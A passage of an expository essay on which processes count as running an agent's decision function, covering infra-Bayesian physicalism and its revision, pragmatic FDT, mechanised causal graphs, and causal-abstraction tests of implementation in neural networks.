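This is a triviality result, but unlike Putnam's it doesn't depend on a free choice of mapping. P counts as running because the agent has assigned each output a definite probability. Any change to the output conflicts with that hypothesis, whether or not the physical world would be different. If the agent instead has Knightian uncertainty about P, its set of distributions includes one that gives "0, off" a probability of 1, so the changed case is allowed and {0, 1} passes. The test can detect that the lamp is independent of P only if the agent has this kind of uncertainty about the output.

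What counts as running therefore depends partly on what an agent knows. If an agent is certain that 6288 + 1048 is 7336, the sum is manifest in every physical state it considers. Kosoy and Appel ask whether this makes the test subjective. They suggest that it may not, because the agent is part of the universe, so once it has learned the sum, something physical encodes it. This reasonably explains why the universe runs the sum, but it doesn't help if we describe only a rock, since the agent's knowledge isn't stored there.

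### How an agent finds itself

An agent could use the test to locate itself in the world. Most mathematical models of learning describe the world in terms of what the agent sees, so they need *bridge rules* to translate the laws of physics into observations, such as the pixels of the agent's camera. Kosoy thinks these rules distort the agent's reasoning. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera and every pixel goes black. "Physics changes when all the pixels are black" is a short addition to a theory about pixels, so the agent takes it seriously. The same hypothesis would be extremely complicated in a theory about particles and fields, because it would have to describe the camera, a complicated object with no special role in physics.

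Kosoy and Appel's agent starts with a description of the physical world from no particular point of view and searches that description for its own source code. This code takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. To test whether a hypothesis predicts seeing a red room, the agent first supposes that its code returns "raise the left hand" on seeing red, and then that it returns "raise the right hand". If the physical world differs between the two cases, the universe runs the agent's code with a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one.

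The agent can also suppose a different output by keeping only the distributions in its set that give every other output zero probability. In the copy dilemma, both players cooperate in every distribution it keeps when it supposes "cooperate", and both defect in every one it keeps when it supposes "defect", so it cooperates. The agent doesn't have to accept a statement it knows to be false, as Schwarz feared an FDT agent would, but it must not already be certain what it will do.

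Kosoy and Appel count an action as under the agent's control only if the universe also ran the agent at every earlier point in the remembered history, and the agent would have acted as it remembers. For example, a simulation that starts with a false memory of ten years in Paris runs the agent's code, but the agent treats the simulation's behaviour as an external fact. If the agent had to take simulations with invented memories into account, it could never trust its memory, and so it could never learn anything.

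The test determines only whether the universe runs a program on a certain input, so exact copies count once. Two runs with different inputs, such as a red room and a green room, count separately. Kosoy told Filan that the number of copies isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms may seem like two copies of an AI, but the count is less clear if the servers stand side by side, or if a single computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. Making a computer's wires thicker doesn't seem to add a copy either.

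This gives a simple answer to Dai's question about the person simulated on a thick computer. The person loses nothing by moving to a thin one, because the same program is still running, but could lose everything in a coin toss that might end the simulation. The agent also doesn't have to compare the lengths of its copies' addresses, as it would under UDASSA. But anyone who thinks it is worse for two people to be in identical pain than for one to be has to reject this part of the theory.

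### Programs that nobody may want to stop

In the first version of the theory, an agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't. Kosoy and Appel's reason is that there could always be another level below the one the agent knows. An agent that describes the world in terms of tennis balls might later describe it in terms of atoms, and find programs running that it couldn't see before.

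Together with the worst-case rule, this limits what the agent can want. Suppose the agent wants a certain program not to run. The program could always be running somewhere out of sight, so in the worst case it is running, whatever the agent does. Kosoy and Appel conclude that the agent must act as though running more programs is never worse, which they call the *monotonicity principle*.

For example, suppose an agent assigns a loss of 100 to a universe that runs a simulation of a person in agony. Someone offers the agent a benefit worth 1 if it starts this simulation.

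| Choice | Worst case for the simulation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | It is already running somewhere | 100 |
| Accept | It is running | 99 |

The agent accepts because exact copies count once, so another run adds nothing to the loss. Most people would refuse and think the agent had made a terrible mistake.

A simpler case shows which preferences the principle forbids. Suppose an agent cares only about two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Having neither must be the worst outcome for it and having both the best, with ties allowed, so it can't prefer the green room alone to both. More generally, the destruction of everything must be the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world can never be bad, however miserable its inhabitants are. A selfish agent must regard its own death as the worst outcome.

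Kosoy and Appel admit that this conflicts with human preferences. They say perhaps humans aren't perfect physicalists, or something is wrong with the theory, or we should accept the principle despite its consequences. They also suggest that an agent might rank death above the worst outcomes because it could never rule out an afterlife. This might explain why someone would choose death over torture, but not why someone would refuse to create another person who will be tortured.

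They also argue that an AI following the principle might rarely do harm in practice, since it would usually have better options than creating a bad world. That depends on which options are available. The agent in the example above would prefer to simulate a happy person, but if it can only accept or refuse the offer, it accepts.

### Ogren's revision

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), by Ogren, gives new definitions that remove the principle. Kosoy devised the mathematics. The revised theory defines a hypothesis directly as a belief about outputs and lists that meets two conditions. First, the actual output must be on the list, as before. Second, if the hypothesis allows a list, it must allow each output on that list to be the actual one. An agent therefore can't be confident of what a program returns unless the universe runs that program.

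To get such a hypothesis from a belief about programs and physics, Ogren uses a *conservative bridge transform*. It begins with the results of the original transform and keeps only those in which the physical world settles as little as possible. In the example with the lamp, this means keeping the longest lists that pass the test. (A final step adds whatever is needed to satisfy the two conditions.)

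| Hypothesis | Lists under the original transform | Lists under the conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | {0} or {1}: P runs | {0} or {1}: P runs |
| Constant | {0}, {1} or {0, 1}: P may run | {0, 1}: P does not run |

In effect, a program doesn't run unless something in the agent's hypothesis requires it to. The agent can now refuse to simulate the person in agony. If nothing else in its hypothesis depends on that simulation, refusing has a loss of 0 and accepting has a loss of 99.

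Ogren proves that the conservative transform always produces a valid hypothesis and can produce every valid one. Another result is that if one program runs only when a second program returns 0, and the second can return only 0 or 1, the universe must run the second program too. This makes sense because we could tell what the second program returned by checking whether the first one ran.

A drawback of the revision is that new information can restore a possibility the agent had excluded, which can't happen under the original transform. Suppose there is only one possible physical state and the agent knows nothing about a program that returns 1 or 2. The conservative transform leaves both outputs open, so the program doesn't count as running. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the list shrinks to {1} and the program counts as running. The conservative transform has treated complete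 ignorance about how the program and the physical world are related as confidence that they are unrelated.

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel considered a similar way to avoid monotonicity and expected it to interfere with learning, but nobody has yet shown whether it does. Ogren describes the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. Such a theory would need *regret bounds*, which limit how much worse an agent does than one that knew the truth from the start. Ogren also leaves open whether the conservative transform is the right one. A proof that only one transform has certain desirable properties would help settle this. Kosoy thinks part of the old asymmetry remains in any case, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't.

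### The rock, the film and the tables

We can apply the test to a single object by describing only that object. The following verdicts are inferences from the definitions, not claims by Kosoy or Ogren. They assume that the agent has Knightian uncertainty about its own choice, and that its hypothesis correctly describes where each object came from.

| Object | If the decision function had returned something else | Original transform | Conservative transform |
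|---|---|---|---|
| Working copy | It would have chosen differently | Runs the function | Runs the function |
| Film of an earlier run | It would have ended differently | Runs the function | Runs the function |
| Table compiled from the function | The entry would have been different | Runs the function | Runs the function |
| Table filled in by dice | The entry would have been the same | May run it | Does not run it |
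| Rock in the sun | The temperature would have been the same | May run it | Does not run it |

The rock does not qualify under the conservative transform, however we label its temperatures, because the test does not use labels. For the same reason, what the minus sign means on MacAskill's foreign calculator does not affect the result.

The film is more surprising, since it fails Chalmers's test for implementation. Adding programs that return the agent's internal state after a hundred steps, two hundred steps and so on would exclude the compiled table, which contains only final choices, but not the film, which settles these outputs too. The transform takes a physical history as a whole, and its result doesn't depend on whether one frame causes the next, so it can't distinguish a film of a run from the run itself.

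The compiled table determines the agent's choice in all twenty situations, so the universe counts as running the agent in each of them, even those that never arise. This is odd if the agent uses the test to find out where it might be. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge a related problem with predictors. If a predictor simulates a selfish agent in an imaginary situation, the agent may have to count the losses it would suffer there as real. They think a theory of unselfish agents could avoid this, but leave that theory for later work.

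The test removes the conflict between the simple mapping account and the lock-step rule in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Under the conservative transform, something can count as running a function only if it depends on what the function returns. But the agent's hypothesis must already include this dependence. For example, a hypothesis could include a rock that will be at 24°C if the agent cooperates and at 19°C if it defects. Under that hypothesis, the rock runs the agent's function.

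If the agent cooperates and the rock reaches 24°C, the observation fits this hypothesis as well as it fits the ordinary one, on which the rock would have reached 24°C anyway. A single choice can't distinguish them, because the agent never sees what would have happened if it had defected. Over many choices it could look for a pattern, but otherwise it has to rely on a prior that favours simple hypotheses. Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel hadn't explicitly defined such a prior for their theory, though she thought one wouldn't be hard to construct.

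## Instances as the agent's own model finds them

Kosoy and Appel's test excludes a rock from an agent's instances only if the agent's own hypothesis already makes the rock's temperature independent of the agent's choice. On one reply to MacAskill, this limit is acceptable because an agent doesn't need an objective fact about which processes are its instances. It can act on its own beliefs about what would vary with its choice.

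### Beliefs in place of facts

In his 2019 comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski suggested that a supposition like "if my decision function had returned something else" could be subjective in the same way that probabilities are. Two reasonable people can assign different probabilities to rain, so that only one of them takes an umbrella, and expected utility theory still gives both of them advice.

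Standard probability theory rules out such beliefs, because it requires certainty about every logical consequence of what an agent knows. A deterministic agent that knows its own code and its situation would have to give probability 0 to every act it won't choose. Demski's answer is *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements without this requirement. He also mentions modal UDT, a formal model in which what counts as possible depends on what the agent can prove, so the agent has several possible worlds to compare even though it will take only one action.

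The LessWrong writer jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, thinks no such repair will save FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it. If a program returns 5, a consistent mathematical theory that can prove the output of every halting program will prove that it returns 5, so adding the assumption that it returns 10 produces a contradiction. According to jessicata, there is therefore no such thing as supposing that the program returns a different output, and FDT is ill-defined because it relies on such suppositions.

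The argument is strong if a supposition has to be consistent with all of mathematics. On Demski's reading, it only has to be consistent with what the agent has worked out so far. The drawback is that an agent can no longer make the supposition once it has worked out its own choice, so it has to finish comparing its options first.

Subjective suppositions are also harder to correct than subjective probabilities. If a forecaster keeps announcing a 90% chance of rain and the days stay dry, we have evidence against her. The LessWrong post *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes a robot that guarantees to deliver pizza by the shortest route and takes an hour. The customer produces a route that would have taken 15 minutes, and the robot replies that it believes this route would have taken six hours. If it really believed that, it chose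 sensibly, and nothing on the trip it made could have shown it that the belief was wrong.

In the pizza example, we can time the other route by sending a second robot along it, but running a decision function again on the same input can't give a different output. This weakens Demski's comparison with probabilities, since people tolerate disagreement about probabilities partly because they expect shared evidence to reduce it.

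### Arrows from one player's point of view

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give a formal way to represent an agent's beliefs about these dependences. In an ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem, the nodes stand for the agent's act, the forecast and the payoff. A *mechanised* graph adds a node for each variable's mechanism, which determines how that variable responds to the others. The act's mechanism is the agent's decision rule. One arrow leads from this rule to the act, and another leads to the predictor's mechanism, which has its own arrow to the forecast.

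The decision theories differ in which node the agent uses and whether it intervenes on that node or conditions on it. Let D be the act, R the decision rule and O the agent's observations. "Do" marks an intervention. Without it, the agent conditions on the node's value, as if it had learned that value.

| Theory | Expected payoff given | Newcomb's problem | Copy dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | D = d, O | One box | Cooperate |
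| CDT | do(D = d), O | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | R = r | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | do(R = r), physical arrows | One box | Defect |
| FDT | do(R = r), logical arrows | One box | Cooperate |

In Newcomb's problem, an agent using CDT intervenes on its act but not on the decision rule that normally causes it, so the prediction stays the same whatever the agent does. An agent using updateless CDT intervenes on the rule itself. If the predictor studied that rule, the rule physically affected the prediction, so the agent takes one box without needing a theory of instances.

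FDT and updateless CDT differ in the copy dilemma, where both players run the same source code. When an updateless CDT agent considers changing the rule, it supposes that the code compiles differently only on its own machine, so the other player stays the same. An FDT agent supposes that the code compiles differently everywhere, so both players change.

In the FDT graph, an arrow leads from the agent's rule to its twin's rule. The twin, reasoning in the same way, would draw the arrow in the opposite direction. If both arrows described the world, they would form a loop, which these graphs don't allow. MacDermott and colleagues mention mutual causation as an alternative, but model the problem "from the subjective first-person perspective of a particular agent". This fits Demski's reading well, since each player can use its own arrow to work out what follows from its choice, and neither has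 to be right about which rule comes first.

However, the agent can't learn from the graph where the logical arrows go. An EDT agent can learn what it needs by watching similar agents face the same problem. A CDT agent could in principle run a trial that assigns acts at random, provided the predictor can't foresee the assignments. FDT still has no comparable method, which MacDermott and colleagues call its "epistemic problem". They suggest updateless EDT as a probable substitute. It needs only observed frequencies, and it seems to disagree with FDT only on problems that some philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

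### Pragmatic FDT

In July 2026, Stuart Armstrong answered MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog with a version of the theory that he calls *pragmatic FDT*. He grants that FDT relies on impossible suppositions and on an undefined notion of when two algorithms are the same, but thinks the underlying idea survives. His agent decides in four steps:

1. It works out which act CDT recommends and the expected utility of that act. This is the default.
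2. It searches for mappings that are likely to hold between its own decision process and parts of the world.
3. For each mapping, it finds the best policy on the assumption that choosing a policy also sets the process at the other end. If the mapping has probability p, the world responds in this way with probability p and otherwise behaves as CDT assumes.
4. Among the mappings whose best policy beats the default, it adopts the one with the highest expected utility. If there are none, it does what CDT recommends.

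Armstrong uses CDT as the default, despite seeing a flaw in it, because people mostly agree about what it recommends, whereas they still argue about EDT. The agent then departs from CDT only when it has found an improvement. To show the flaw, he imagines a predictor who runs her forecasting program before the agent chooses, runs it again afterwards, and then looks at what the agent did. All three results should agree. But when a CDT agent considers choosing differently, it imagines only the last result changing, even though the second run also comes after its choice.

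The agent must also be able to carry out the policy. In the Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him later. The cheapest policy would be to look trustworthy without intending to pay, but a human may not manage that. Armstrong suggests that the best achievable policy might be to become sincerely willing to pay by concentrating on gratitude.

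To say what a mapping is, let f be the agent's function and g the function of some other process. A relabelling φ pairs the inputs of f with the inputs of g, and the outputs of f with the outputs of g, in a way that can run in either direction. The two functions are *isomorphic* if

g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹

Reading the right-hand side from right to left, we translate an input of g into an input of f, apply f, and translate the result back. For MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves inputs alone, adds a minus sign to any output without one, and removes it from any output that has one. Given 3 − 8, the ordinary calculator shows −5. φ turns this into 5, which is what the foreign calculator shows. The equation holds whatever the minus sign means to the people who use it.

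A mapping between two systems can be partial. For example, one calculator may have a key that the other lacks. Similarly, an agent facing its exact copy needs to know only that both will cooperate or both will defect, even though far more of their thoughts match.

Armstrong's agent decides whether a mapping holds by methods that people already use to compare programs. The same code on two machines computes the same function unless something interferes, such as a hardware fault or a number too large for one machine's memory. Two sorting programs may work differently and still return the same list. If the agent can't see inside a process, it can try many inputs and look for one where the two processes disagree. If someone claims to be a predictor, the agent can check her record and run randomized trials, in case she is relying on a superficial correlation. Armstrong points to related work in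 game theory, in which players submit programs that can read each other's source code. At first, cooperation required identical programs, but later authors found ways for different programs to cooperate.

### The economy and the warm rock

Armstrong says the agent needs an *exploitable* isomorphism between a brain and the American economy, one whose inputs and outputs the agent understands well enough to see how its policy would affect the world. He does not claim that no isomorphism exists. Nobody has proposed a plausible candidate for an exploitable one or given a reason to expect one. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's essay argued similarly that the economy would have to contain something like a full simulation of a human brain, and was willing to accept that, if it did, a person could slightly influence it by choosing.

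This is a good reply in the case of the bank that pays 10 for a warm rock. Suppose the agent already expects its copy to match its move, and gives probability p to a mapping on which the rock is warm if the agent defects. Defecting gains an expected 10p from the bank and loses 2 in the game, so it is better only if p is above 20%. A mapping that somebody wrote after watching the rock warm up doesn't justify a probability close to that. But if the bank offers two million, any probability above one in a million is enough, and having no reason to believe a mapping doesn't give the agent a reason to put its probability below one in a million.

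### A simulator, a gene and a shrewd human

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who simulates the agent, φ pairs the agent's choice with the simulation's choice. Let p be the probability that this mapping is true, and b the probability that box B is full if the mapping is false. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, one-boxing is better if p is above 0.1%, as in the reply to MacAskill. This threshold doesn't depend on b, which adds the same amount to the expected payoff of both options. If a true mapping means only that the forecast is right 99% of the time, the threshold rises to about 0.102%.

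This calculation takes the mapping into account for both options, but Armstrong's first step, read literally, values the default without it. On that reading, if the CDT agent also gives probability b to the box being full, it values taking both boxes at 1,000 + 1,000,000b and one-boxing at 1,000,000p + 1,000,000b(1 − p). One-boxing is worth more only if p(1 − b) is above 0.001.

| b | Smallest p at which one-boxing beats the default |
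|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 10% |
| 0.999 or more | None |

In the last row, the agent would take both boxes even if it were certain that the predictor had simulated it. The rule needs a small correction so that the agent values the default act, too, as though the mapping might be true.

In Armstrong's second version of the problem, the predictor checks for a gene that correlates 99.9% with two-boxing. The only candidate mapping would pair the agent's decision with its gene. To confirm that mapping, Armstrong says, we would have to see the gene change depending on the decision, and genes don't do that. So the agent finds no mapping and takes both boxes.

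The low threshold is a problem when the agent doesn't know how the predictor works. If the search finds nothing, Armstrong's agent falls back on CDT, which amounts to giving probability zero to every mapping it failed to find. But if the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it overlooked a genuine link, which is ten times the threshold, then by the logic of the third step it should take one box.

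Armstrong's verdict on a shrewd human predictor has a similar problem. He grants that her good instinct for people gives her forecast a real connection to the agent's decision process. But because her instinct is limited, he thinks the agent should usually take both boxes. With these prizes, taking both is right only if the connection has less than a 0.1% chance of holding. If box B could contain only $2,000, the threshold would be 50% and his verdict would be reasonable.

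Armstrong uses this case to answer MacAskill's objection that FDT's advice switches abruptly as a crude predictor becomes more sophisticated. He accepts that it does, and adds that the advice switches again if the agent becomes clever enough to tell when it is inside the simulation. The agent's best policy is then to take one box in the simulation and both in reality, which pays $1,001,000. On his account, the advice changes whenever a usable mapping appears or disappears.

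He treats other cases more briefly. The agent cooperates with an exact copy and smokes in the lesion problem. If CDT already recommends the best joint outcome against a copy, using the mapping gains nothing, so the agent ignores it. He also says that the agent ignores the mapping and reverts to CDT when someone tries to extort it by predicting it. This is hard to reconcile with his example of a hacker who attacks only companies that he predicts will pay. In that example, the CDT agent pays the ransom, while the agent that acts on the connection refuses and is rarely attacked.

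### What makes a mapping true

The equation alone is too weak to support the third step. A mapping can be partial, so it can satisfy the equation with only one input, and a relabelling like Putnam's can then match "cooperate" to whatever temperature a rock reached. Testing more inputs rules out the rock but not the dice table in Newcomb's problem, which agrees with the agent's function in all twenty situations without depending on it.

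The equation relates the functions that the two processes actually have. In the third step, however, the agent considers functions it might have had and assumes that the other process would have changed to match. A critic of FDT made a related complaint in an online discussion, saying that a physical system's outputs determine which function describes it, not the other way around.

So p has to be the probability that the other process would have differed if the agent's function had differed, not the probability that two functions are isomorphic. This relation is subjunctive dependence, and Armstrong relies on it when he asks whether anyone could see the gene change with the decision.

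This isn't fatal, because in many cases he has also said how to test for it. We could give many agents randomly chosen decision rules and see whether the forecasts match those rules. They would if the predictor simulates each agent, but not if she reads their genes. MacDermott and colleagues describe the same kind of trial as a way to get the model that updateless CDT needs.

If the players are copies, the result depends on when the experimenter intervenes. Changing the code before it is copied changes both players, while changing one player afterwards leaves the other the same. Both are good experiments, but we can't tell from either which one resembles the agent's choice. She couldn't run the first experiment on twins that arose independently on opposite sides of the universe.

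### Between evidential and causal theory

If the agent estimated p from how often two things go together, p for the gene would be 99.9% and pragmatic FDT would give the same advice as EDT. A reader who defended FDT under Bentham's Bulldog's essay came close to estimating p this way. He said that working out how one's decision to vote relates to other people's is an empirical problem, not a flaw in the theory, and that voting might make sense if one's influence on similar voters is at least 0.02. But a survey would also find a correlation if the same storm kept neighbours at home. To estimate its influence from the survey, the agent has to exclude the effect of anything that would have kept the neighbours at home regardless of its own reasoning.

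If the agent instead accepted only physical trials like the one with random decision rules, it would be following updateless CDT. It would take one box against the simulator and defect against its copy. Under pragmatic FDT, the agent also accepts an inspection of the two programs as a reason to suppose that both change together. Defenders of CDT reject this assumption, and Armstrong's procedure gives them no new reason to accept it. An agent that already accepts it can use the procedure to find the processes that matter without settling what every rock computes.

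### Agents that search differently

Armstrong accepts that agents with different abilities to find mappings will "legitimately decide differently". No agent could find them all. He points out that an agent that assumed it could find every existing mapping might run into contradictions, for example over a mapping that exists only if the agent can't find it. He therefore gives the agent fixed standards of evidence, to stop it from deriving arbitrary conclusions from a false supposition. He concedes that a predictor could defeat the method by rewarding the agent for choosing its second-best policy.

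An agent that overlooks a mapping between its decision process and another agent's can make that mapping fail, whereas a chess player who overlooks a winning move doesn't change the position. In a prisoner's dilemma between two similar agents, the better searcher may find such a mapping and cooperate. If the other finds nothing, it follows CDT and defects, so the first agent gets 0 and the second gets 5. The mapping fails because the second agent's search is part of its decision process.

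If the mapping holds with probability p and the other player otherwise defects, the first agent's expected payoff is 3p from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate only if p is above a third. Its estimate of p has to include the chance that the other player will find the mapping and trust it enough to act on it. Exact copies avoid this problem because they search equally well.

Even equally able agents can disagree if they start with different priors. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that puts p at 0.05% takes both boxes, while one that puts it at 0.2% takes one. Randomized trials of the predictor should bring their estimates together. Two agents could disagree in the same way about a twin on the far side of the universe, but no trial would bring them closer, because they disagree about which supposition to make rather than about anything they could observe.

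## Causal tests of implementation in neural networks

Armstrong's agent looks for mappings between its own decision process and other parts of the world. If one of those parts is an artificial neural network, the agent could look inside it. A network consists of layers of *units*, each holding a number, and the numbers in one layer determine those in the next. Researchers can pause a run at any layer, overwrite some of the numbers, and see how the output changes. Nobody can do this to a rock or, with the same precision, to a brain, so researchers have used neural networks to test causal requirements on implementation experimentally.

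### Swapping a variable between two runs

An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if we can match parts of the network to the algorithm's variables so that changing a part has the effect that changing its variable would have. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard base an account of implementation on this relation. Like Chalmers's conditionals, the relation covers states the system would not have entered by itself, but in a neural network an experimenter can produce those states.

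Suppose the task is to say whether two pairs of binary digits are alike, meaning that both contain equal digits or both contain unequal ones. One algorithm uses an inner variable, First, to record whether the digits in the first pair are equal, and another, Second, to do the same for the second pair. It answers "yes" if First and Second agree.

A small network, adapted from one by Geiger, Harding and Icard, has two units for each pair of digits. For a pair x and y, one unit holds x − y and the other y − x, with negative results replaced by 0. Both units are 0 if the digits are equal, and otherwise one of them is 1. If a is the sum of the first pair's units and b the sum of the second pair's, the output is |a − b| − 0.99(a + b), again with negative results replaced by 0. An output of 0 means "yes", and 0.01 means "no".

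To perform an *interchange intervention* on First, we run the network on one input, the source, and record the first pair's units. We then run it on another input, the base, and overwrite those units with the recorded values.

| Run | First pair's units | Second pair's units | Network's output | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: 1, 0 and 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 (no) | Unequal, equal: no |
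| Base: 1, 1 and 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 (no) | Equal, unequal: no |
| Base with First from the source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 (yes) | Unequal, unequal: yes |

The network answers "no" to both inputs, so it can't have got its "yes" by copying either answer. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which a network and an algorithm agree. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) traces this measure to work by Geiger and colleagues from 2021 onwards, and credits Wu and colleagues with making such swaps practical in large language models in 2023.

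### Changing the coordinates

Trained networks often spread a variable over many units. In 2024, Geiger and colleagues examined a network trained on a harder version of the equality task and found no group of units that matched the algorithm's variables. They found a match after rotating the layer's coordinates, so that each new coordinate mixed several units. To make a swap, they converted the layer's numbers into the new coordinates, replaced some of them, and converted the result back. A search program adjusted the rotation until the swaps gave the algorithm's answers.

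A *translation* is any reversible change of coordinates. Some translations make a network pass a causal test for the wrong reason. In an example from Geiger, Harding and Icard, a circuit has two inner parts, D1 and D2. D1 records whether the first two digits are equal, but nothing uses it. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four digits, and the output copies D2.

No part of this circuit records whether the second pair is equal, but we can define a variable E that is 1 if D1 and D2 agree and 0 if they don't. On every ordinary run, E is 1 exactly when the second pair is equal, so D1 and E look like First and Second. If we change D1 and hold E fixed, we have to change D2 too. The output then changes as the algorithm requires, but only because we overwrote the answer when we changed D2 to fit our translation.

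### A theorem about every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that unrestricted translations make the test trivial. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Different inputs always produce different numbers in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the numbers leads to each possible answer.
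- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

Given these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task has a translation under which the network passes every interchange intervention. The proof builds this translation layer by layer.

1. Ordinary runs, together with swaps in earlier layers, produce only countably many states of the layer. The translation gives each state new coordinates, chosen so that any one coordinate is enough to identify the whole state. This is possible because there are uncountably many real numbers.
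2. We can therefore read off the value of a variable from whichever coordinate we match to it. The spare coordinate keeps a record of the earlier variables.
3. A swap may combine coordinates from different runs into a list that no ordinary run produces. We work out what the algorithm would answer in that case, then translate the list back into an unused state of the layer from which the network gives that answer. We never run out of such states, because a small enough change to a state leaves the answer the same.

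As with Putnam's rock, writing this mapping requires running the algorithm first. But this mapping holds for every input and every swap, not just for one run as Putnam's did. Interventions alone therefore don't block triviality when any mapping is allowed.

The second assumption makes each layer resemble Chalmers's input memory, which enters a different state for every sequence of inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that this assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers, the usual type of language model, when their weights are random. Their proof assumes that the network computes with unlimited digits. Actual computers round numbers, so the theorem doesn't establish how well the construction works in practice.

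Chalmers requires each part to have a separate region, which would exclude the construction because every new coordinate can depend on the whole layer. But this requirement would also exclude the trained network whose variables appeared only after a rotation. Defenders of causal accounts need a rule that allows the rotation but not the construction, and Sutter and colleagues doubt that anyone has a principled one.

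### Untrained language models that pass

They tested how easily a computer can learn such translations, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In each test sentence, one of two people gives something to the other. For example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and Kristi gives it to someone. The model should continue with "Juana".

The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. It answers B for ABAB and A for ABBA. For each model, Sutter and colleagues trained a second neural network to translate the model's middle layer, using swaps labelled with the algorithm's answers. They then measured accuracy on held-out swaps.

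Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet models of every size reached 100% accuracy on the swaps with random weights, before training. In the largest model, an eight-layer translation was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to master the task only after about 3,000 steps. Rotations reached near-perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

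An untrained model can't pick the right name on its own, so the ability must come from the translation. Using the same sentence as source and base would show this, because the swap then changes nothing and the model gives its usual unreliable answer. Requiring models to do the task without swaps would exclude the untrained ones. But the theorem already assumes that the network can do the task, so a competent network would still count as running every algorithm for it.

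Another check also exposed the translations. When the test sentences used names that were absent from the translation's training data, accuracy was low.

Results varied more on an equality task whose inputs were four short lists of numbers instead of digits. In a small network with random weights, flexible translations reached over 80% accuracy for the algorithm with two inner variables. But for an algorithm that copies the first list into a variable and then computes the answer directly, accuracy stayed near 50% even in trained networks. Further tests suggested that the network contained the necessary information but that the translation was too small to use it. Geiger, Harding and Icard stress how hard these translations were to find, but this was true only for the copying algorithm.

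### Counting the explanations of a small network

Allowing only simple mappings doesn't guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then searched for explanations in two ways.

First, they looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still give the right answers after the rest is deleted. They found 85 perfect ones. For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret its units as logic gates that were consistent with the units' values. This gave 45,543 interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

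Second, they took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of units that matched the algorithms' inner gates. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. XOR has 56 formulas of the relevant depth, so by testing only two they probably missed other mappings.

Some of the 159 mappings differ only in where they place the same algorithm in the network. Others differ in which algorithm they assign to it, and this is more than a difference in labels, because Méloux and colleagues didn't count exchanging 0 and 1 as a new interpretation. The two algorithms go through different intermediate steps, much as Shagrir's voltage circuit performs different operations on its two readings.

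The problem grew as they made the hidden layers wider:

| Units per hidden layer | Median number of circuit interpretations | Median number of perfect mappings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of mappings and circuit interpretations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the final layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. These experiments don't establish how many explanations a large language model has, because nobody can list them all.

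Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation of a network needs to be unique. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which make the same predictions about motion using different basic quantities. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may likewise be content with either of two algorithms, but someone who wants to know which steps it actually goes through needs a stricter test. Choosing the smallest circuit would be one such test, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that a single extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation.

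### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the triviality theorem and keep causal abstraction as their account of implementation. If any translation is allowed, a network satisfying the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They don't consider this empty, because we can use each translation to control the network as though it were running the algorithm. But they deny that every true claim about implementation explains what a system does.

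A good explanation, in their view, should also predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If she uses the algorithm with two inner variables, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also be able to do the task with arrows. If she can't, we have misdescribed what she learned. They cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found by linear translations helped predict how language models handled new versions of a task.

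This resembles Schweizer's defence of the simple mapping account, but the standard for a good explanation is easier to test. The translations for untrained language models fail this standard because they broke down on new names. But Geiger, Harding and Icard say that if we want to explain only one precisely specified behaviour of one system at one time, we could hardly ask for more than causal abstraction provides. An agent that wants to know whether a copy is running its decision function on a single occasion is in nearly this situation, where the permissive account rules out very little.

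### Restricting the mapping in advance

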